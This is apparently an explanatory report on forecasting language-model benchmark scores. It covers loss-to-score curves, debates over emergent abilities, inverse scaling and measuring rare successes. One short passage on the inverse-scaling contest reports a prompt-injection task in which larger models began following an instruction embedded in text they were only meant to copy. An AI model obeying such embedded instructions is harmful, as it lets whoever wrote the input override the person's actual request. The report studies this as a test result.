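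## Turning a predicted loss into a predicted benchmark score

Developers usually forecast a benchmark score by forecasting a loss and then converting it into a score, using a curve fitted to models whose loss and score they already know. The conversion can magnify a small error in the loss, and the curve may be wrong, so score forecasts have a more mixed record than loss forecasts.

### The two steps

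Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, describe a version of this method for multiple-choice tests. They start from the loss on the correct answers instead of the loss on general text. The model reads a question followed by its correct answer, and they add up the penalties on the answer's tokens and divide by the answer's length in bytes. This task loss is in bits per byte, where one bit is 0.693 nats. They forecast it with the Chinchilla formula, using new constants for each test.

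A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, then converts the task loss L into the share of questions the model gets right:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

At high losses, accuracy stays near b, about the score from guessing. As the loss falls, accuracy rises towards a + b. It is halfway between b and a + b when L equals L₀, and k sets how steep the rise is.

Bhagia and colleagues take the option with the lowest loss per byte as the model's answer. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter, but models can't do this reliably until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder of small models tested this way would give the forecaster almost nothing to fit.

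### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a ladder of models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOPs and wants to forecast the score of a 10²² FLOP model on a test with four options per question. The numbers are invented. The task loss on the ladder follows

L = 0.40 + 0.80·(C/10¹⁹)^(−0.12)

and the conversion curve has b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 8 and L₀ = 0.75. For the large model, C/10¹⁹ is 1,000, so L is 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.437 = 0.749 and the forecast accuracy is 62.6%. The table also shows the forecast if the predicted loss is 5% too high.

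| Compute in FLOPs | Task loss | Accuracy | Accuracy with the loss 5% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.200 | 27.0% | 26.2% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.007 | 33.5% | 30.9% |
| 10²² | 0.749 | 62.6% | 57.0% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.516 | 90.0% | 88.1% |

The same percentage error in the loss changes the score by less than a point at the bottom of the curve and by 5.6 points in the middle. The slope at the midpoint is ak/4, which is 1.5 here, so an error of 0.01 in the loss there changes the score by about 1.5 points.

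The shape of the curve is also uncertain. No model in the ladder scored above 33.5%, so the ladder contains very little information about where accuracy levels off. A curve with a ceiling of 85% instead of 100% (k = 8.13, L₀ = 0.786) agrees with the original to within a tenth of a point across the ladder. For the large model, it gives 59.4%. If the developer uses this curve and also overestimates the loss by 5%, the forecast drops to 54.9%, almost 8 points too low.

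### Averages and single tests

The most accurate published forecasts are for averages over many tests. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections. They converted the loss on general web text into the average error rate, meaning the share of wrong answers, over 17 tests. Their curve was an exponential:

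error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a very weak model, and k and γ determine how quickly the error rate falls as the loss falls. The researchers fitted the curve to six models with at most 1.4 billion parameters and used it to forecast the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took 20 times as much compute as the six together. For models trained on the RedPajama collection, the forecast average error rate was within 0.05% of the actual one.

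That figure was partly luck. The same method was off by 0.14% on a second collection and 2.94% on a third. When Gadre and colleagues removed the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the fit, the RedPajama error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They concluded that forecasting a score requires larger models in the ladder than forecasting a loss.

Forecasts for single tests were far worse. On HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the forecast of the model's error rate was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it was off by 5% to 29%.

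Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict scores on individual benchmarks for two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They based their predictions on a ladder of 16 smaller models, which combined four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters with four amounts of data. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models combined. The 7-billion-parameter target used about 80 times as much compute as the largest ladder model, and the 13-billion-parameter target used about 200 times as much.

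| Test | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

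The forecasts were within about 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. On the other four tests the average error was 6.9 points. An error of 10 points on ARC-Challenge is large when the two targets are only 2 points apart.

Both steps contributed to the ARC errors. The forecast loss was too high, and the curve gave too low a score even for the correct loss. On ARC-Challenge, the curve alone would have put the 7-billion-parameter model's score 7.6% too low, which accounts for nearly 5 points of the 10.4-point error. On Social IQa, the forecast loss was too high but the curve gave too high a score for a given loss, so the errors partly cancelled. An accurate final forecast therefore doesn't show that both steps were accurate.

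Bhagia and colleagues found that scores on the badly forecast tests often varied more between neighbouring checkpoints of the same run. They had already left out two other tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the ladder models didn't improve steadily on them. Including those two would probably have raised the 6.9-point average.

### Delphi and borrowed curves

Marin used the two-step method to forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, and the ladder stopped at 3 × 10²⁰, so Marin couldn't fit a conversion curve to its own small models. Instead, it used the ladder to forecast smoother quantities, which were the log-probability of each option for MMLU and a loss in bits per byte for the maths and programming problems. It then fitted the conversion curve, a sigmoid, to a pool of models from outside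 the ladder.

This only works if models trained on different data get about the same score at the same loss. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, checked this for MMLU. They fitted the two steps to their own models and found that three held-out families, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, lay close to the fitted curve. That is good evidence for MMLU, but it may not carry over to rather different kinds of task, such as writing a program that must run correctly or doing a chain of arithmetic that must end in the right number.

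The result also depended on how Held and colleagues presented the questions. When models answered by choosing a letter, the best one scored 82.0%, but training compute explained only 28% of the variation in the loss. When they measured the loss on the answer text without listing the options, compute explained 68% of the variation, but the best score dropped to 57.7%. As a compromise, they listed the options and measured the loss on the letter and the answer text together. Compute then explained 61% of the variation, and the best model scored 81.3%. So some of the unpredictability people attribute to a benchmark comes from the format of the questions, and a forecaster can remove part of it by changing the format, with only a small drop in the best score.

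### Skipping the loss

If the two steps add up their errors, it might be better to forecast the score from compute directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried this at Apple with a formula that has only two constants:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Suppose Q is 40% at 10²¹ FLOPs and α is 0.2. As compute increases from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs in tenfold steps, Q is 3%, 10%, 23%, 40%, 56% and 69%. The gains grow at first and then shrink, so this simple formula also produces an S-shaped curve.

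Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. For the main test, they used a fixed data mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% maths, with 20 training tokens per parameter. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times that compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, with an error of 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge and 5.6 on GSM8K.

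They also fitted two-step forecasts to the same runs. The direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% for a two-step forecast with a sigmoid and 6.7% for one with a straight line. This comparison seems to leave out seven of the 12 benchmarks, because 2.0% is also the direct formula's average error on five of the multiple-choice tests. The direct formula's average error over all 12 was 4.7%.

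Bhagia and colleagues had also tried forecasting in a single step, and reached the opposite conclusion for MMLU and HellaSwag. The direct method is probably a good choice when the small models already score well and the extrapolation is short. Extrapolating by 6.7 times is much easier than extrapolating by 80 or 200. The direct method also needs scores to fit a curve to, and Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than 5 points above guessing. By that rule, Marin would have had no usable runs for GSM8K, because van Adrichem and colleagues measured scores of only 0.5% to 2% for all Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs.

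The results also depend on the data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of web text, scores on code and maths were no better than guessing. They caution that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test, and that they studied a single training recipe without post-training. Their formula also implies that a model trained with unlimited compute would get a perfect score. That can't happen on a benchmark with mislabelled questions, so they offer a version with a lower maximum score.

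### Why other researchers find scores unpredictable

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined Gadre and colleagues' data on 46 tests, one test at a time. Only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or had no trend.

The choice of text for measuring the loss mattered too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When the loss was measured on C4, the RedPajama models scored higher at the same loss. This reversed when the loss was measured on program code, even though the models and their CoQA scores had not changed.

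The likely reason is that C4 contains little code. A model trained on it has a high loss on code even if it is good at conversation, so its curve shifts towards higher losses and it appears to do well for its loss. Such a plot is therefore a poor way to choose between training texts. A conversion curve fitted to models trained on one corpus can also be wrong for models trained on another.

Averaging partly explains how the same models could produce both these findings and a forecast accurate to 0.05%. If 17 forecasts are each off by about 20% and the errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 5%. Errors on real tests are partly related, so they cancel less reliably, but a forecast can still be right about the average and badly wrong about HellaSwag.

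The choice of tests also matters. Gadre and colleagues selected their 17 tests from the same 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above guessing. This is a sensible way to avoid fitting noise, but it removes many of the tests on which small models show no progress. CommonsenseQA still passed the filter, although Lourie and colleagues found that its scores changed direction as the loss fell.

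Lourie and colleagues also set a demanding standard for "predictable", which required scores to follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted sudden S-shaped rises as irregular because such rises are hard to extrapolate, but someone with models on the steep part of the curve could fit a sigmoid to the scores on some of these tests. The 39% is specific to one set of models and one standard, and is not the share of all benchmarks that can be forecast.

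Differences in set-up explain some of the remaining disagreement. Ten tests appear in both the data of Gadre and colleagues and DataDecide, the collection of small models that Magnusson and colleagues used to compare training corpora. Lourie and colleagues found that three of the ten showed different trends in the two datasets. CommonsenseQA scores improved smoothly in DataDecide, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ scores had no visible trend there because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Krajewski and colleagues avoided such differences by keeping the recipe and the test format fixed, as a developer with a scaling ladder would.

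The two groups make fairly similar claims. Gadre and colleagues say they left accurate forecasts of single tests, harder tests such as MMLU, and the effects of post-training to later work. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from only two projects, which may share unknown biases, and that better methods may overcome the problems they found. They recommend that researchers check for a predictable trend in their own set-up before relying on one. That check is essential for a developer who needs to predict one particular score, because successful forecasts of an average score or of someone else's models are weak evidence that this score can be predicted.

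### What the average loss hides

Two models with the same loss can differ in which tokens they predict well. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of four correct tokens, and another assigns 0.9 to three of them and 0.086 to the fourth. Both have an average loss of 0.69 nats. If the fourth token is the answer to a question and the rest is routine wording, the first model has a much better chance of answering correctly.

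In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a forecaster can use this lost detail. They trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on the score histories of 144 public training runs. NeuNeu forecasts a new run from the scores over the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to 256,000 separate tokens. Over 66 tests, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoids fitted to the average loss. Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoids the true later losses, so the sigmoids' error came entirely from converting loss to score.

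A version of the network given only the earlier scores achieved about 90% of the improvement, and the token probabilities added the other 10%, or less than 0.2 points. Replacing the token probabilities with the average loss brought no benefit over the scores alone. So separate token losses contain useful information that averaging removes, but a run's own early scores are much more useful for prediction.

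NeuNeu can't replace a ladder, because it needs the first fifth of the run it is forecasting, whereas Bhagia and colleagues used only much smaller models. It is more useful for deciding which runs to continue. Given the first 20% of two runs, it picked the one with the better final score 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the sigmoids. It also worked on larger models and on a design that isn't a pure Transformer, where the sigmoids' errors were about four times as large as on runs similar to those in the fit. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, so its accuracy on tests that require a written solution is unknown.

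A less drastic remedy is to split the loss by subject. *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (Chen et al., 2025) forecasts a separate loss for each kind of training text, such as general text and code, and uses a small neural network to convert the losses into scores. For most benchmarks, its forecasts for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters were within 10% across different data mixtures. Another option is to look at how a model ranks each token of an expert's solution, weighting some tokens more than others. Patel reports that ranking models by such measures gave a correlation of 0.81 with their true ranking on new reasoning tests, compared with 0.36 for ranking them by ordinary loss.

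Averages over subjects also conceal that some parts of the loss fall faster than others. To measure this, Held and colleagues trained 255 models on three corpora with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs and fitted a power law to the ratio of two losses:

G = γC^Δβ

G is the loss on one kind of text divided by the loss on a reference text, and γ sets the starting gap. If Δβ is negative, the gap closes as compute C grows. On one corpus, the loss on MMLU's science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as compute grew a hundredfold, while the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61. The humanities loss was 29% higher at the start and only 3% higher at the end, which makes Δβ about −0.05.

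A forecaster who assumed that both losses fall at the same rate would have badly overestimated the humanities loss. But extending the fitted ratio by another factor of 100 would put the humanities loss 17% below the science loss, and nothing in the data supports such a reversal. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so it can't show where the two curves flatten. Held and colleagues treat these laws as diagnostic rather than fundamental.

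Other gaps widened. Held and colleagues compared the loss on written English from different countries with the loss on American English. The loss fell for every variety, but with each tenfold increase in compute, the relative gap grew by 0.3% to 0.8% for Nigerian English and by 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English. The gap shrank for Canadian English. On one corpus, small models did worse on Singaporean than on Nigerian English, but the order reversed at about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Across ten varieties, the loss tended to fall faster for countries that had more English speakers online when researchers collected the texts (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84). That suggests the gaps depend on how much of each variety the training data contain, though ten countries are too few to rule out other explanations.

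## Why benchmark scores jump, stall or reverse with scale

Lourie and colleagues found that scores improved smoothly as loss fell on only 39% of the tests they examined. The other tests departed from this pattern for several unrelated reasons, and a forecaster has to know which one applies. A different score will reveal steady progress hidden by an all-or-nothing score, but no change of scoring will help if larger models learn something that smaller ones don't.

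### Scoring rules that hide gradual progress

Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and earns a point only if every token is correct. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is correct with probability p³⁰.

| Chance that each token is correct | Loss in nats per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers that are fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
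| 80% | 0.223 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 90% roughly halves the loss and adds 4 points to the score, while raising it from 90% to 95% halves the loss again and adds 17 points. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, so the sudden rise in the score comes from the scoring rule.

Small tests make the rise look even more sudden. A model with 80% accuracy per token gets about one 30-token answer in 800 fully correct, so on a test of 100 such questions it will score zero about 88% of the time. If the answers were five tokens long, the same model would get 33% of them fully correct and would appear to have the ability.

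### The argument over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a range of model sizes and then rose well above it. One was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed, so their explanation for the flat scores was wrong.

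Wei and colleagues acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers fell while their scores stayed close to random guessing. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tests, where the model doesn't have to write a long answer. They also couldn't use the loss to predict where the scores would start to rise.

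Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, went further and argued that the researcher's choice of score creates the jumps. They started from the formula above, while admitting that tokens are not independent, and tested it on GPT-3 family models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. The share of exactly correct answers jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models were exactly correct more often than guessing would be.

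Schaeffer and colleagues also found that over 92% of the jumps that an earlier survey had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under two scores, exact match and picking the right option. This percentage is fairly weak evidence, since it depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those scores. Rescoring the same outputs is a better test. When they did this for tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps, using the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model assigns to the options, the jumps disappeared.

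In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that people want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. The two-step forecasts described earlier have since provided some evidence, though only for certain tests.

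*Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory blog, 2023) gives the example of an athlete whose jump height rises gradually with training, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises suddenly. Success on a long chain of reasoning can rise suddenly too, because one wrong step can ruin the rest. But nobody may know how to divide a task into predictable steps until a model has solved it, so forecasters may not have a smooth measure when they need it, even if one exists.

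The other part of the reply is that some jumps remain under smooth measures. Wei gave the example of converting words from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself bends sharply as models grow. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provided more systematic evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, whatever the model's size.

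Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and found the same threshold. The Brier score also changed above the threshold, but they argue that such a change needn't mean the model is getting better at the task. The threshold value of 2.2 applies only to their text, vocabulary and network design. Still, a smoother score would not have been enough to forecast the later improvement from their weaker models alone, because the probability of the correct option showed almost no sign of it in those models.

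### How wrong options change the score

On a multiple-choice test, a model's score also depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied this with five model families and twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025). For each question, they measured how closely models' results tracked training compute at each step of the scoring.

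The scoring starts with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write. The next step divides the probability of each listed option by the total for all the listed options. The model's answer is the option with the largest share, which earns one point or none. Two models can give the correct option the same probability and still get different results:

| | Correct option | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Third wrong option | Points |
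|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The loss on the correct option is 0.92 nats for both models, so even a perfect forecast of that loss could not determine the score. It could not determine the Brier score either, which is 0.48 for model A and 0.62 for model B (lower is better).

A larger model can do worse on a multiple-choice question even though its loss on the correct answer is lower. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the only wrong option 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, but its share of the combined probability has fallen from 67% to 44%, so the larger model gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options usually both rise as compute increases,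 but that for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the correct answer's probability was divided by the total probability of all the answer options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting the resulting shares to Brier scores made little further difference, but marking each answer simply right or wrong weakened the correlation again. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

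Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these shifts don't cancel out over thousands of questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer, so the average probability on wrong options is little help in predicting it. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately on every question, but don't yet know whether such forecasts would be accurate.

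This mechanism is a good explanation for why scores are harder to predict than losses. Total scores can still be predictable, because an accurate total requires much less than a close correlation on every question. Bhagia and colleagues, for example, forecast MMLU and HellaSwag scores well without modelling the wrong answers.

### Runs that succeed or fail by chance

Most scaling curves show one run per model size, so they don't show how much the result would change with another seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers from hundreds of seeds at each size. One task was to add numbers of length 40 after training on examples of up to length 35.

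At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had mostly failed. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy generally rose gradually with size. But the most common result jumped from failure to success, and a curve with one run per size would probably show a similar jump. In a counting task, using the same data and hyperparameters, Zhao and colleagues found one random seed whose scores jumped at a certain size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

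Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises steadily from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a developer who trains once at each size will see only scores of 5% or 90%, and chance determines where the jump appears. The scores may even rise, fall and rise again. The best possible forecast for one large run is therefore the probability that it succeeds and its likely score if it does.

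The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored the addition task with a smoother measure, replacing exact match with the largest loss on any token of the answer. The task also had a real minimum model size. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Most runs succeeded only at sizes above this minimum, so the size at which a single curve jumps can be a poor estimate of the smallest model capable of the task.

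The evidence from language models is less direct, because training a large one dozens of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues took two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset their last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, and did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the data were MMLU questions, some copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format, while others scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. The larger model consistently scored at about the level of guessing or higher. Copies of the smaller model also fell into separate groups by their loss on MMLU, but not by their overall training loss.

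These 80 runs were partial restarts from one pretrained model, not full pretraining runs. They show that two runs with nearly the same overall loss can differ sharply on one skill, but not how often this happens in the largest models. The skill here was largely the ability to give a valid answer.

### When larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes. It awarded no grand or second prizes, partly because many of the tasks didn't show that the failures would matter in practice. The organisers tested entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including private ones that entrants couldn't use when designing their tasks.

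McKenzie and colleagues propose four reasons why scores fall on some tasks as models grow. Larger models may repeat memorised text when the instructions call for something else. For example, when told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", a model may write "fonder". Larger models may also imitate common mistakes in human writing, or do an easier task than the one set, for example by overlooking the "not" in "A beagle is not a type of" and choosing "dog". They may also pick up a misleading pattern from the examples in the prompt.

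Hindsight Neglect, one of the winning tasks, is an example of the last kind. The prompt describes ten bets, each correctly labeled as the right decision or not. All the good bets won and all the bad bets lost. The final question describes a bad bet that won. David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he earned $5. His expected loss was $46.70, so the bet was the wrong decision, but a model that judges by the outcome will answer that it was the right one.

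The smallest models did about as well as guessing. Accuracy dropped below that level at around 10²² FLOPs, when models could apparently follow the pattern in the examples but not work out the value of the bet. It fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have expected GPT-4 to do very badly. OpenAI used this task to illustrate its warning that some capabilities remain hard to predict. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belonged in the same series as the earlier models, and whether the tested version had received reinforcement learning from human feedback.

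*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already tested PaLM on all 11 winning tasks. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models can do only the distracting one, and large models can do the real one. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. They had only four sizes of PaLM, and on several tasks the largest still did no better than the smallest.

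The prompt also affected the trend. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the four remaining declines became flat or U-shaped. On a logic task called Modus Tollens, an example with written reasoning brought models of every size close to 100% accuracy. A downward trend measured with one prompt is therefore poor evidence of how larger models will perform with another.

Other trends went from improving to worsening. In the Prompt Injection task, models must copy or capitalise a sentence even if it contains an instruction. Loss improved up to about 10²¹ FLOPs, then worsened as models began to follow the instruction. GPT-4 also did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap, the task with the altered quotations. The contest selected tasks on which models got worse, so its results can't be used to estimate how common such reversals are.

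Later models have overcome some of these failures. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on the contest's tasks. Most of the models were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect at every length of reasoning. The experiment varied how long the models reasoned, not how large they were, so it does not show which change in the models made the task easy.

Reversals still occur on other tasks. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared smaller and larger models that process both images and text, and found that the smaller one did better in a minority of comparisons. When the models reasoned step by step, the smaller one still did better in 96 of those 375 comparisons. In some of the others, it lost its lead because it got worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports average accuracy of 66.1% for small models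 and 41.5% for large ones, but only on problems selected because they show inverse scaling, which makes a gap almost inevitable.

### Separating measurement failures from real changes

A jump comes from the measurement if it disappears when researchers rescore the same outputs or ask more questions, as GPT-3's jumps in arithmetic did. The decline on Hindsight Neglect was real. The task has only two options, so accuracy far below 50% means that the model usually gives the wrong one more probability, and a smoother score would also have shown a decline. The larger models had learned to use a pattern that smaller ones couldn't follow. The groups of successful and failed runs are also real, because they remain visible in the loss.

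Multiple-choice scores can mix changes in what a model knows with changes in how it answers. A model may learn more about a subject while a shift between two wrong options hides the gain. It may also appear to have learned the subject when it has only learned to answer with a letter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing whether a jump still appears with a different score, with a different prompt, and when easy and hard questions are examined separately. It also recommends looking for a new mechanism inside the model.

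Researchers can sometimes identify such a mechanism. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer can solve only if it has enough layers for the problem's difficulty. A network with too few layers can't represent a full solution, so no score will show gradual progress towards one. This is the clearest kind of real threshold, but the task is artificial, and few jumps in published benchmarks have such a definite explanation.

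*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that in the Pythia language models, the probability of the correct token rose sharply as the models learned which earlier tokens to draw on. The timing varied randomly between seeds, and larger models learned these patterns sooner on average. Unlike grokking, these changes can appear as sudden drops in the training loss. A forecaster might therefore estimate how likely a model of a given size is to have learned a pattern, but only after finding out which pattern the task needs. For most benchmark jumps, nobody knows which pattern that is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, still lists as an open question which jumps reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

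## Forecasting tasks on which small models score zero

A forecaster can extend a trend in scores only if the small models get some answers right. When they all score zero, a flat line fits the results, but so does a curve that rises sharply just beyond the largest of them. In one test, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a school mathematics competition. The sigmoid predicted a score of nearly 100% for the model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 12%.

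A model that scores zero on a task usually still has some chance of solving it, but a short test will almost always miss a pass rate of 1 in 10,000. A forecaster can try to measure such a small pass rate, or to raise it by fine-tuning the small models or giving them hints.

### Counting rare successes

OpenAI measured small pass rates to forecast GPT-4's results on the HumanEval programming problems. Its formula was

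−mean(ln p) = aC^(−b)

where p is the pass rate on a problem, C is the compute, and a and b are positive constants. Suppose b is 0.15 and the left side is 4 for a model with a thousandth of the large model's compute. Its pass rate, as a geometric mean over the problems, is then 1.8%. Models ten and a hundred times smaller in compute have pass rates of 0.35% and 0.03%, and the forecast for the large model is 24%. With one attempt per problem, the smallest of these models would look useless, but its pass rate lies on the same curve as the others.

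Averaging the logarithms gives hard problems more influence. If a model's pass rates on two problems are 50% and 0.1%, the ordinary average is 25% and the geometric mean is 2.2%. Raising the lower rate to 1% barely changes the ordinary average but more than triples the geometric mean. But the mean logarithm alone does not determine the usual benchmark score, so OpenAI's forecast was not a forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%.

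The logarithm of zero is also undefined, so the method needs every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and split the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, on which GPT-4's result was very close to the forecast. It reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

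OpenAI registered these forecasts before training ended and used only information from before it began. That is an advantage over the later tests described below, which are all backtests. But the company gave no figures for the errors, and it dropped the hardest problems, including the ones that small models can't solve even with many attempts.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, worked out where such a formula could come from. A model's chance of writing a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the loss on each token falls towards zero as cN^(−α), where N is the number of parameters, and α is the same for all of them, the pass rate is

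p = e^(−cN^(−α))

with c now added up over the tokens. Plotting ln(−ln p) against ln N then gives a straight line. The derivation assumes that one correct answer is much more likely than all the others, which is doubtful for programs that people can write in many ways.

To measure p, they let a model keep trying a problem until it had succeeded once or twice or had made 100,000 attempts, then divided successes by attempts. The estimate is too high on average, because a lucky early success produces a high estimate. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of about 7 in 1,000. The large model's measured score has the same bias, so the forecast may still match that score, but it is a forecast of the estimate and not of the true pass rate.

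Hu and colleagues trained two series of models and used those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the results of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They fitted one curve to the average pass rate and a separate curve to each problem. For problems the small models hardly ever solved, they predicted the loss on the correct answer and converted it into a pass rate.

| Test and series | Measured pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast problem by problem |
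|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
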